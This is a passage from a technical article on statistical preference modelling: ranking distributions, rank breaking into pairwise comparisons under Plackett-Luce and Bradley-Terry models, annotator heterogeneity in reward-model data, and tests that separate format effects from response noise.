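The probability of choosing A never rises as the set grows, and we can fill in the other choice probabilities so that regularity holds for them too. But 50% of people rank A above B, including 40% of the population who also rank it above C and 40% who also rank it above D. These two groups must overlap by at least 40 + 40 − 50 = 30% of the population, so at least 30% of people should choose A from the full set, but only 20% do.

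Block and Marschak turned this reasoning into a set of inequalities. The one that fails here is:

P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, B, C}) − P(A from {A, B, D}) + P(A from {A, B, C, D}) ≥ 0

If a ranking distribution exists, the left-hand side is the probability that C and D both rank above A while A ranks above B, so it can't be negative. In the example it is −10%. There is a similar inequality for every option and every set that contains it. Its left-hand side is the probability of choosing the option from that set, minus its probability from each set that adds one option, plus its probability from each set that adds two, and so on with alternating signs. Four options give 32 inequalities, and ten give 5,120.

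Block and Marschak showed that every ranking distribution satisfies these conditions. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if choices from every set satisfy all of them, at least one ranking distribution fits. The theorem applies to exact probabilities, so a researcher with real data also has to allow for sampling error. The task is easier with full rankings, because the researcher can compare the shares in those rankings directly with the pairwise labels and top choices.

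### Finding hidden types of people

A ranking distribution describes a population, but it doesn't show whether people differ from one another or each person's answers vary. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, make this precise for pairwise labels. If 100 anonymous people split evenly between two options, everyone may be answering at random, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the question forced them to pick. Anonymous labels reveal only the average direction of preference, which is the same in all three cases.

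Asking the same person twice can separate random answers from lasting differences between people. If everyone answers at random, two answers from one person disagree half the time, just as answers from two strangers do. If half the people firmly prefer each option, strangers still disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if each answer counts as +1 or −1, the disagreement rate between strangers exceeds the average rate within one person by half the variance between people's average answers. This assumes that people's memory of their first answer doesn't affect their second. To detect when people have no preference, the researcher has to let them abstain.

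Developers of AI systems look for lasting differences in preferences because they may want to serve different users differently. They usually know little about the annotators who compare responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without annotator information, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate from pairwise data how much annotators' rewards vary.

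Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show how opposite tastes cancel out. Suppose half the annotators give responses A, B and C strengths of 16, 4 and 1, and the other half give them strengths of 1, 4 and 16. The first group chooses A over B with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so the average is one half. The other pairs also average one half. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this happens for any pair when the two halves of the population have exactly opposite utilities. The pairwise labels therefore look the same as those from annotators who are all indifferent.

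With three responses on show, the two populations separate. Each group picks B with probability 4/21, or about 19%, whereas indifferent annotators would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and co-authors from 2012, under which one best-of-three choice from each of a very large number of people is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. It has several conditions:

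- Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its relevance and style, and the weights express her taste.
- Given those weights, she chooses according to Luce's formula.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero, for each response on show.
- Her weights are independent of the features of the responses she sees.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

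The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that each person's answers vary according to Luce's formula. Under that assumption, any departure from the formula can be attributed to differences between people. Without it, identical annotators whose moods change from day to day could produce the same top choices.

The features also matter because they let the researcher combine answers about many different responses. When the options have no known features and each type of person has its own free set of strengths, three options may not be enough to determine the types. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that for a population of two Plackett-Luce types, pairwise labels combined with top choices from the full set don't generally determine the types. Choices from sets of two, three and four options together do, and so do rankings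 of four.

Chidambaram and colleagues used a simulation to test the advantage of offering three options instead of two. They created three artificial personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user make a single choice between phrases. They then trained a group of language models to find the types and measured how often the best model for each type predicted its preferences. When users chose from three phrases, accuracy was 58% for each of the opposite types, compared with 52% and 55% when they chose from two. For the third type, accuracy was 63% with three phrases and 65% with two. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached between 71% and 77%. A choice from three also carries more information than a choice from two, which may explain some of the gain for the opposite types.

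Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can also reveal an individual's weights if the researcher learns that person's choice probabilities for enough different pairs. This takes at least as many pairs as there are weights, which is impractical for a large reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under mild conditions, if the researcher only wants to recover the distribution of types.

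In the evenly split population, half the members choose A over B and B over C, and the other half choose the reverse in both pairs. If all six orders are equally common instead, only one person in six chooses both A over B and B over C. Each pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a researcher who discards the record of which answers came from the same person can't tell the two populations apart.

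## Is a ranking split into pairs the same as pairwise labels?

A diner who ranks curry, pasta, salad and soup in that order has in effect answered all six pairwise questions about them. Researchers often analyse those six answers as pairwise labels, because methods for pairs are fast and familiar. Statisticians call this rank breaking. If the researcher keeps every pair, the probability that one item beats another is the same in the pairs as in the rankings. But the pairs carry less information than the same number of separate answers, and some ways of choosing which pairs to keep give wrong estimates even when the Plackett-Luce model holds.

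### Which pairs to keep

A ranking of K options contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. From the diner's ranking, a researcher could keep:

- all pairs, which gives six comparisons
- the winner against the rest: curry over pasta, curry over salad, curry over soup
- adjacent pairs: curry over pasta, pasta over salad, salad over soup
- everyone against the last: curry over soup, pasta over soup, salad over soup

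A best-of-K choice can be split only into pairs that set the winner against each of the other options. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses this split to estimate the probability that one product beats another from records of which product customers picked from a larger set. A ranking of only the top few places yields more pairs than a best-of-K choice but fewer than a full ranking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of pairs for the top m of K options as m(2K − m − 1)/2, so a respondent who orders her top three out of nine supplies 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 pairs.

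Splitting each ranking into all its pairs reproduces the pairwise probabilities of any ranking distribution, whether or not it follows the Plackett-Luce model, because the share of A-B pairs that favor A equals the share of rankings with A above B. For the three groups of curry eaters, medium therefore beats mild in 60% of their pairs. If we keep only the pairs that set each ranking's winner against the other options, only first places count, and mild wins 40 of its 65 comparisons with medium, or 62%.

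Even all pairs match the pairwise labels that the same people would give only if one ranking distribution lies behind both formats.

### Strengths of 5, 3 and 2

The person in the earlier example ranks A, B and C by the Plackett-Luce model with strengths 5, 3 and 2, so A beats B with probability 0.625. We can group her six possible orders by the places A and B take.

| Places of A and B | Probability with A ahead | Probability with B ahead | A's share |
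|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.583 |
| First and third | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.700 |
| Second and third | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.625 |

Each way of splitting the ranking uses some of these rows and ignores others. All pairs use every row, and A wins 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the comparisons. The other three ways give:

- winner against the rest (first two rows): 0.500/0.800 = 0.625
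- adjacent pairs (first and last rows): 0.425/0.714 = 0.595
- everyone against the last (last two rows): 0.325/0.486 = 0.669

Comparing the winner with the rest gives the right result for A and B because they come first with probabilities 5/10 and 3/10, which are in the same ratio as their strengths. The row for second and third place is also right on its own, because C has already been ranked first and the person makes an ordinary Luce choice between A and B.

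Adjacent pairs understate A's advantage over B because they leave out the comparisons between first and third place, where A does best. When A and B take the top two places, the person has picked both, so their order is weaker evidence of which is stronger. The product of their strengths appears in the formula for both orders and cancels, leaving odds of only (10 − 3)/(10 − 5), or 7 to 5, that A comes first. Pairing each item only with the last-placed one overstates A's advantage because it leaves out the rankings where A and B take the top two places.

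The result for last places also depends on whether the person ranks from best to worst or from worst to best. If she repeatedly picks the worst remaining option, with weights of 1/v, pairing each other option with the last gives exactly 0.625, and pairing the winner with each other option gives 0.642. Using all pairs gives 0.625 in either direction.

These errors grow with the length of the list. With ten options again, one of strength 9 and the rest of strength 1, the strong option beats any other with probability 0.90. It wins one adjacent comparison unless it is ranked last, which almost never happens, and loses one unless it is ranked first, which happens half the time. It therefore wins about two for every one it loses, so adjacent pairs give an estimate of 0.67. Comparing every option with the last-ranked one gives more than 0.999, because the strong option comes last in only one ranking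 in 48,620.

### Which splits recover the true strengths?

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges on the true values as the data grow. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out which ways of splitting complete rankings into pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett-Luce model. They represent a split as a graph whose points are places in the ranking, with a line between two places if the researcher keeps the comparison between the options in those places. They prove that a split is consistent exactly when, for any two options, the odds that one beats the other in the comparisons kept equal the ratio of their strengths. We applied this test to A and B above.

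The basic consistent split compares the option in one chosen place with every option below it. It is consistent because the person fills that place by a Luce choice from the options that remain. Combinations of these splits for different places are also consistent, so a researcher can use all pairs, all pairs that include at least one of the top few places, or all pairs among the bottom few options. Comparing the bottom few options with one another is different from comparing every option with the last-placed one. Adjacent pairs are consistent only if all the strengths are equal.

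To estimate the strengths, Azari Soufiani and colleagues solve one equation for each option i:

Σⱼ P(i over j) × vⱼ = vᵢ × Σⱼ P(j over i)

Here P is the share of rankings that supply each comparison. When all pairs are used and the strengths are the true ones, every term on both sides equals vᵢvⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), so the equation holds. In simulations with up to 1,000 Plackett-Luce rankings, using all pairs was about as accurate as fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly, and it ran faster. Using only adjacent pairs was faster still but less accurate.

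Zhao and Xia proved that no other splits of Plackett-Luce rankings are consistent when the researcher estimates the model by maximising the likelihood of the pairs. The researcher may give each place its own weight, including zero, but must give the same weight to all the comparisons between that place and the places below it. For normal noise, and for a class of other symmetric distributions, they proved that a split is consistent only if it uses all pairs and weights them equally.

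The normal-noise example from earlier shows why. A also beats B with probability 0.625, but A comes first with probability 0.517 and B with probability 0.299. Pairing only the winner with the rest therefore estimates the probability that A beats B as 0.517/0.816 = 0.633. The error is small, but collecting more rankings wouldn't remove it. Using all pairs avoids the error because the result doesn't depend on how the person chooses her first place.

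### Rankings with gaps

Keeping every available pair can still give a wrong estimate if respondents report only part of their ranking. Suppose each person names only the worst of A, B and C. The researcher can then compare each of the other two options only with the worst one, and weighting all these comparisons equally gives an estimate of 0.669 instead of 0.625. The estimate is off because each person's answer determines which pairs can be compared, so the available comparisons are not a fair sample of all pairs.

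Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain how to choose and weight pairs from partial rankings. The researcher first finds the separators, which are options that rank above at least one other option and for which the data show exactly which options rank above and below them. The researcher then keeps only the comparisons between a separator and the options below it, and gives all the comparisons for one separator the same weight.

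In their example, a person's data on six options show that P is best. Q, R and S come next, with Q above R but S not placed relative to either. T is fifth and U is last. The data imply 13 pairs. P and T are separators, so the researcher keeps P against the other five and T against U. The remaining seven pairs are also true of the person's ranking, but including them generally biases the estimates. When only the worst option is known, there are no separators and so no usable pairs.

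Different separators can have different weights without affecting consistency. Khetan and Oh recommend 1/(K − p) for a separator in place p out of K. The five comparisons for P then have weight 1/5 each and the one for T has weight 1, so each separator's comparisons together count as much as a single answer. They tested the method on simulated rankings of 128 options drawn from a pool of 1,024, with eight randomly chosen places revealed. Its squared error was inversely proportional to the number of rankings. When they instead used the same number of randomly chosen pairs, weighted equally, the error stopped falling as the number of rankings grew, although it could be smaller with few rankings.

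A researcher could instead use the exact likelihood, by adding up the probabilities of all the complete orders that fit each answer, but this quickly becomes impractical. If a respondent reports which option she puts tenth and which nine she puts above it, those nine could be in 362,880 different orders. The exact likelihood is easy to compute when respondents rank their top few options in order, and in Khetan and Oh's simulations of that case, weighted pairs were as accurate as the exact likelihood.

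### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

A ranking of nine options yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the third pair adds no information.

This dependence doesn't bias the estimates from complete Plackett-Luce rankings. Han and Xu call the all-pairs fit a "quasi-likelihood" because it multiplies the pairs' probabilities as if they were independent. They prove that its estimates still converge to the true utilities, even as the number of options grows, provided there are enough comparisons and they connect the options well.

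The standard errors, however, will be too small if the researcher treats the pairs as independent. Suppose all nine options are equally popular and people rank them at random. Each option is then equally likely to win any number of its pairs from zero to eight, so its number of wins has a variance of (81 − 1)/12 = 6.67. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be only 2. The true variance is therefore 3.33 times as large as the researcher assumes, and the true standard error is 1.83 times as large. As a result, a 95% confidence interval for the utility gap will contain the true gap only about 72% of the time.

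For K equally popular options, the ratio of the variances is (K + 1)/3. By this measure, one ranking of nine options gives as much information about the utility gaps as about 11 independent pairwise labels spread evenly over the pairs, and a ranking of three gives as much as about 2.25 labels.

The remedy is to treat the whole ranking as the unit of data. Zhao and Xia's formula for the standard error does this by measuring how much the combined contribution of all the pairs varies from one ranking to the next. Resampling whole rankings can give a similar result. If the same person supplies several rankings or pairwise labels, resampling people is safer because one person's answers reflect the same tastes.

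Another approach is to use only pairs with no option in common. Under the Plackett-Luce model these pairs are independent, because the model is equivalent to drawing an independent random time for each option and ranking the options by those times. But nine options give only four such pairs, and the researcher has to choose them before seeing the ranking. Without the model, even these pairs can depend on one another. In Yellott's example of four equally popular options, A above B and C above D occur together more often than they would if they were independent. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for whether two sets of pairwise comparisons have the same probabilities. The test assumes that the comparisons are independent, and the paper presents separate tests for rankings.

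Splitting a ranking into pairs can also make people look more consistent than they are. Nine options form 84 sets of three. If someone answers all 36 pairwise questions by tossing a coin, on average a quarter of these sets, or 21, will form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). If they instead rank the nine options at random, none will, so their preferences will look perfectly consistent. The usual check for careless respondents, which is to remove anyone with too many circles, therefore can't catch them when the pairs come from a single ranking.

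Circles can still appear when the researcher pools the pairs from many people, as in the earlier population whose majorities form a cycle.

### The likelihood of the pairs or of the whole ranking

A researcher with complete rankings can avoid splitting them into pairs by choosing the utilities that make the observed rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce formula. Machine-learning researchers call that probability the K-wise likelihood. The pairwise likelihood instead multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the pairs split from the rankings.

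Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare fitting a reward model to full rankings with fitting it to the pairs those rankings split into. They studied the pairwise method because OpenAI had used it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. They assume that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both methods converge to the true weights, with errors that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rankings.

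With enough data, the K-wise fit is the more accurate of the two, because maximum likelihood makes the best use of large samples when the model is correct. For smaller samples, Zhu and colleagues give only upper limits on the error, and the limit for the K-wise fit contains an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses. They think this factor probably comes from a loose proof rather than a weakness of the method. They also assume that K is small, because people struggle to compare many options at once, and cite advice to ask about no more than seven.

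For complete rankings, the difference in accuracy is modest. If all the options are equally popular, we can calculate both large-sample variances exactly:

- K-wise fit: (K − 1)/(K − H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K
- pairwise fit: 4(K + 1)/(3K)

For two options, the variances are equal. For three options, a researcher who splits the rankings needs 4% more of them to reach the same accuracy, and for nine options, 14% more. The increase never exceeds a third, however long the list. So when the model is correct, splitting complete rankings into all pairs loses little accuracy, as long as the researcher calculates the standard errors properly.

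### When the model is wrong

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the two fits converge on the same utilities. If people rank in some other way, each fit is only an approximation, and the two approximations can rank different options first.

Suppose 55% of people rank the options A, B, C and 45% rank them C, B, A. Then 55% prefer A to each of the other two, and nobody ranks B first. The table gives the estimated strengths from each method, scaled to add up to one.

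| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places only | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| All pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Whole rankings, Plackett-Luce | 0.345 | 0.411 | 0.245 |

The model fitted to whole rankings rates B highest, even though a majority prefers A to B. It also predicts that B will get 41% of the top choices, but nobody ranks B first.

The methods differ because they give different weight to positions in the ranking. Han and Xu show that the all-pairs fit sets utilities so that each option's expected rank equals its average observed rank. The average ranks here are 1.9 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.1 for C, so this fit ranks A first.

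The K-wise likelihood instead treats each ranking as two choices, one from all three options and one from the two that remain. B always loses the first choice and wins the second, so it wins half of the choices it appears in, compared with 38% for A and 29% for C. In the all-pairs fit, the option ranked first wins two comparisons and the option ranked second wins one. With nine options, the option ranked first wins eight of the 36 comparisons and the option ranked eighth wins one, whereas the K-wise likelihood counts each of these placements as a single choice.

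We can check this explanation by changing only the weights in the pairwise fit. Khetan and Oh weight each comparison with first place by 1/2 and the comparison between second and third by 1. With these weights, B beats A by 45 to 27.5 and C by 55 to 22.5, so B now wins the pairwise fit too. The choice of weights changes the winner here, although under the Plackett-Luce model it would affect only the accuracy of the estimates.

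Azari Soufiani and colleagues found a similar divergence in 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They took the Plackett-Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings as the true answer, then compared the methods on samples of different sizes. Plackett-Luce estimates approached this answer fastest, estimates from all pairs came next, and estimates from adjacent pairs did not converge on it. In their simulations, using all pairs had worked as well as fitting Plackett-Luce, and they attribute the change mainly to the model's poor fit to the sushi rankings. Because the benchmark was itself a Plackett-Luce fit, the experiment shows that the methods disagree on these data, not that using all pairs is less accurate.

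This can mislead a researcher who is comparing formats. If he fits a Bradley-Terry model to pairwise labels and a Plackett-Luce model to rankings, A will win with the pairwise labels and B with the rankings, even if the same people answered both times from the same fixed orders. If he instead splits the rankings into all pairs with equal weights and fits the Bradley-Terry model to both data sets, A wins in both, provided every pair has the same number of answers.

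## How can a real disagreement between formats be told from noise?

A researcher can tell a real disagreement between formats from noise by asking people the same questions twice in each format. People sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, so the repeats show how much mismatch to expect if the format makes no difference.

### How often people disagree with themselves

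Suppose each diner has a settled preference between curry and pasta but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If she is asked twice, her answers differ when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, whether both questions are pairwise or one is a ranking. So if 18% of diners rank the two dishes in the opposite order to their pairwise choice, that is no evidence that the format matters.

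Real error rates can be of this size. Carbone and Hey (1995), in *A Comparison of the Estimates of Expected Utility and Non-Expected-Utility Preference Functionals*, asked 40 people to choose between two lotteries at a time, and repeated most pairs with left and right swapped. People contradicted themselves 12% of the time, which is what a constant error rate of 6.4% would produce. But the error rate varied between pairs. On one pair, 40% of people contradicted themselves, and on others nobody did. In eight further questions, one lottery was plainly better than the other, and only one of the 320 answers was wrong. People mostly change their minds about options that are close in value, so a researcher should measure noise on the same pairs she uses to compare formats.

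A researcher also needs to repeat both formats, because one may be noisier than the other. Suppose diners make independent mistakes, putting a given pair of dishes in the wrong order in 5% of pairwise labels and 20% of rankings. Two pairwise labels will differ 9.5% of the time, two rankings will differ on that pair 32% of the time, and a label will differ from a ranking 23% of the time. A researcher who repeated only the pairwise question would see disagreement rise from 9.5% to 23% and might wrongly conclude that preferences had changed with the format.

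To see what noise alone predicts, we can turn each disagreement rate D into an agreement score, 1 − 2D, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for coin tosses. The scores here are 0.81 for two labels, 0.36 for two rankings and 0.54 for one of each. The last is the geometric mean of the other two:

√(0.81 × 0.36) = 0.54

With real data, the score across formats can be somewhat lower than this even if preferences don't change, because the two formats may be noisy on different pairs. If errors are independent, the score can be higher only by chance. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which is easier when the format stays the same. That would make both formats look less noisy than they are.

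### When more people switch one way

If switching came only from noise that was equally common in both formats, about as many people would switch from curry to pasta as from pasta to curry. Researchers therefore often look for one-sided switching. For example, *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* uses an exact binomial test to compare the number of people who choose a safer lottery but rank a riskier one higher with the number who do the opposite.

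One-sided switching is better evidence than a high rate of disagreement, but it isn't proof. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer option, S, in both formats, and the other 30% prefer the riskier one, R, in both. The error rate is again 5% in pairwise choices and 20% in rankings.

| True preference | Choose S, rank R higher | Choose R, rank S higher |
|---|---|---|
| S (70% of people) | 13.3% | 2.8% |
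| R (30% of people) | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| Everyone | 14.5% | 8.5% |

Most of the switching comes from mistakes in the rankings. S has more supporters, so most of the people who make those mistakes prefer S. In a study of 400 people, we would expect 58 to switch one way and 34 the other. A binomial test would give a p-value of about 0.02, and the researcher might report that ranking makes people take more risks.

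What noise does here is pull the result towards an even split. S has 70% support, but 68% of people choose it and only 62% rank it higher. In general, if a share p of people prefer S and everyone makes mistakes at the same rate e, the observed share is:

½ + (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

As long as people are right more often than wrong, 1 − 2e is between 0 and 1, so noise can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. The noisier format must also show the smaller majority. If 68% of people choose S but only 40% rank it higher, equal error rates can't explain the difference. They also can't explain it if 68% choose S and 75% rank it higher, but repeated questions show that rankings are noisier than choices.

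The rule can fail if one side makes more mistakes than the other. Suppose the 70% who prefer S do so only slightly, and the other 30% strongly prefer R. In a noisy ranking task, the first group might make mistakes 40% of the time and the second group 5% of the time. S would then rank higher in only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5% of rankings, so the majority would reverse although nobody's preference had changed. A researcher could detect this by repeating the ranking. About 47% of the people who chose S in the pair would change their answer between rankings, compared with 14% of those who chose R.

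The clearest evidence of a real difference comes from people who answer consistently within each task but differently across tasks. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) found a similar pattern when they compared choices with valuations, in which people put a price on each option. Responses were highly regular within each kind of task, even though people's valuations and choices differed systematically.

### Separating scale from preference

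When researchers compare estimated utilities instead of individual answers, a difference in noise between formats shows up as a difference in scale. They therefore need to check whether multiplying all the gaps between options in one format by a single number gives the gaps in the other.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test in 1993. For example, suppose a researcher has pairwise labels and rankings for A against B and for B against C. The table shows two possible results for the rankings. Each percentage comes from 200 people, and each person supplies only one of the comparisons, so the answers are independent.

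| Data | A over B | B over C | Utility gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels | 69% | 60% | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Rankings, if only the scale differs | 60% | 55% | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Rankings, if the preferences differ | 60% | 69% | 0.4 and 0.8 |

The researcher first fits each format separately, using four numbers (two gaps per format), and then fits both together, using three (one shared pair of gaps and a multiplier for the scale of the rankings). The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the separate fits to the joint one. If the formats share the same relative utilities, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

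If both gaps are half as large in the rankings, a joint fit with a multiplier of one half is as good as the separate fits. If one gap shrinks and the other grows, no single multiplier fits both gaps. The statistic is then about 7.1, so the researcher concludes that the preferences differ.

She tests the scale only if the first step finds no difference, by setting the multiplier to one and checking whether the fit gets worse. With the halved gaps, the statistic for this step is about 4.6, so she concludes that the rankings are noisier. If the first step had found different preferences, there would be no shared set of utilities to multiply, so the second step would have no clear meaning.

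*Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* is an example of this, but it compares countries rather than formats. The researchers asked people in South Africa and Zimbabwe to choose between hypothetical implants and tested whether they could pool the answers. In the first step, they found that preferences differed by country (test statistic 44.47, p < 0.01). They could not test for a difference in scale, so they analysed the two countries separately.

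Many comparisons of formats omit the multiplier. Carbone and Hey's participants also ranked 44 lotteries, and the researchers fitted seven theories of choice under risk to each person's answers. For six of the theories, the estimates differed significantly between the formats for about 90% of people. But those estimates included the amount of noise, so a difference in noise alone could have produced a significant result. In the seventh theory, people maximise their average winnings, so the only number to estimate is the noise. That estimate still differed significantly between the formats for 18 of the 40 people. Some of the difference may reflect the theory's poor fit, because behaviour that the theory doesn't explain is also counted as noise.

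Even when researchers allow for scale, how well they can separate it from preferences depends on the model. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning from Stephane Hess and John Rose that models in which both vary between people may be unable to separate them. The method of analysis can also produce differences that scale doesn't explain. In the earlier example where a Bradley-Terry fit and a Plackett-Luce fit gave different winners, no multiplier could reconcile their utilities, although everyone answered from one fixed order.

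The test is impossible with only two options. Each format then has only one gap, and a positive multiplier can turn one gap into the other if both have the same sign. The rule about majorities therefore applies again, and only a reversal, or a larger gap in the format known to be noisier, would suggest a change in preference.

### Comparing the probabilities directly

The test by Rastogi and colleagues directly compares the two sets of pairwise probabilities for many pairs at once, so it doesn't need a model of utilities.

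The test has to allow for chance differences between samples. If a population is evenly split between two options and ten people compare them in each format, the two observed shares will typically differ by about 22 percentage points even though the formats agree. Summing the squares of such differences over many pairs would give a large total from chance alone. The test therefore corrects each squared difference so that its average is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows with the true difference between them.

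The correction needs at least two answers about each pair in each format. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with only one answer, no test can reliably tell whether the two sets of probabilities are the same without making assumptions about them.

To test whether the total is too large to be due to chance, the researcher randomly shuffles the answers about each pair between the two formats and recalculates the total, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a total at least as large as the real one. When both data sets consist of rankings, she splits them into pairs to calculate the total but shuffles whole rankings, because the pairs from one ranking depend on one another. This version doesn't produce too many false positives, whatever the distribution of rankings.

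Comparing rankings with pairwise labels mixes the two kinds of data. A simple solution is to choose one pair from each ranking without looking at the answers, then use the pairwise version of the test.

Rastogi and colleagues applied the pairwise version to an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers compared pairs of items and others gave each item a numerical rating, which the researchers then converted into pairwise comparisons. There were six tasks:

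- guessing people's ages from photos
- counting spelling mistakes in paragraphs
- estimating distances between cities
- judging the relevance of search results
- judging the quality of advertising taglines
- judging the pitch of piano notes

The test compared 2,017 direct answers with 1,671 converted ones and found a significant difference (p = 0.003). Each worker gave several answers, but the shuffling treats these as independent, so the p-value may overstate the evidence.

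The result concerns ratings, not rankings, and it doesn't show that people's opinions depended on the format. The test can detect any difference in the probabilities, including one caused only by a difference in noise. In the example with S and R, with enough data it would detect the gap between 68% and 62%, although everyone's preference was the same in both formats. Most of the Mechanical Turk tasks had right answers, so workers might have been more accurate in one format.

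The test found no difference between two seasons of football in four European leagues (p = 0.971), but it could easily have missed small changes because any two teams played each other at most twice a season. The version for rankings, applied to 5,000 full rankings of ten kinds of sushi, found differences between men and women, between people under and over 30, and between people from eastern and western Japan.

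### Ranking ten life values twice

The most direct recent comparison of format effects with ordinary inconsistency is by Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. They asked people how important ten life values were to them, including benevolence, security, hedonism and power. People's values usually change over years, so a different answer a few minutes later probably comes from noise or the way the question was asked.

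In the ranking task, participants dragged the ten values into order. In the best-worst task, they saw 11 sets of five or six values and marked the most and least important value in each. Every value appeared six times. Its score was the number of times a participant marked it most important, minus the number of times they marked it least important, divided by six. For example, a value marked most important four times and least important once would score 0.5. Sorting the values by score gives a list that researchers can compare with a ranking.

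Liang and colleagues ran three experiments, each with different people. Participants did the ranking task twice in the first, the best-worst task twice in the second, and both tasks in random order in the third. Some participants saw the same labels both times, while for others the labels changed, for example from "hedonism" to "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent".

Liang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and the table gives its average over participants. Ten values form 45 pairs. Without ties, tau is the share of these pairs in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite orders, which equals the earlier agreement score averaged over all the pairs.

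| | Two rankings | Two best-worst tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 101 | 100 | 148 |
| Tau, all participants | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Tau, same labels | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Tau, changed labels | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

With the same labels, a person's ranking agreed better with their best-worst answers (tau = 0.75) than with their own second ranking (0.55). The gap between 0.75 and perfect agreement therefore need not come from the format, though a researcher who had run only the third experiment might have concluded that it did. A tau of 0.55 means that about 10 of the 45 pairs changed order, as would happen if people made mistakes on 13% of pairs each time they ranked.

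We can also compare the observed agreement across formats with the geometric mean, which is what noise alone would predict. For all participants, the prediction is √(0.47 × 0.69) = 0.57 and the observed agreement is 0.60. With changed labels, both are 0.36. With the same labels, the prediction is 0.67 and the observed agreement is 0.75. A real effect of format would push agreement below the prediction, which did not happen in any of the three cases. The higher value may be due to chance, or the people in the third experiment may have been more careful.

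The average orders were close too. Participants in the ranking and best-worst experiments put the same five values at the top, starting with benevolence, and the same two at the bottom, with power last. Only tradition and hedonism swapped places. Changing the labels reduced agreement far more than changing the format did.

Liang and colleagues didn't have each person repeat both tasks, so the comparison relies on the three groups being equally consistent. An average tau could also hide a small effect on one or two values. The result may not carry over to other topics. Liang and colleagues cite Carl Johan Lagerkvist's 2013 study of beef packaging labels, in which ranking and best-worst scaling did not agree.

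Much of the inconsistency in the rankings was in the middle places. When people ranked the values a second time, the value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for tenth. If the second ranking had been completely random, each place would have changed 90% of the time. These figures appear to include participants whose labels changed, so they overstate ordinary noise. Part of the difference between places also arises because a value in the middle can move up or down, while one at the end can move only one way.

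Another reason, suggested by the best-worst scores, is that the middle values were nearly equal in importance, so a little noise was enough to change their order. With the same labels, the average score fell by 0.40 from first place in the ranking to second and by 0.38 from ninth to tenth, but by only about 0.11 per place in between. This is consistent with Carbone and Hey's results, where participants rarely made mistakes when one lottery was plainly better.

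Ties explain some of the best-worst task's advantage. The ten values usually had only about seven different scores in the best-worst task, whereas a ranking forces people to separate all ten. If a participant has three pairs of equally important values and orders each pair by tossing a coin, her two rankings will have an average tau of 42/45, or 0.93, even if her other preferences stay the same. If four values are tied together instead, the average falls to 0.87. Forced tie-breaking could therefore account for perhaps a quarter to a half of the gap between 0.55 and 0.82.

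The best-worst task also collects more information, with 22 answers each time instead of one ordering. Participants averaged 8.60 minutes on the best-worst experiment and 4.60 on the ranking experiment. In the extra time, they could have ranked the values again, and averaging the two rankings would have reduced the noise. A standard formula from psychological testing suggests this would raise the agreement from 0.55 to about 0.71, but the formula is for ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for tau.

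## Do people rank options as they choose between them in pairs?

People put weights and handwriting samples in almost the same average order whether they rank them or compare them in pairs. But when one lottery offers a larger prize and another offers a better chance of winning, a majority can choose one of them in a pair and yet rank the other higher.

### Weights, handwriting and beliefs

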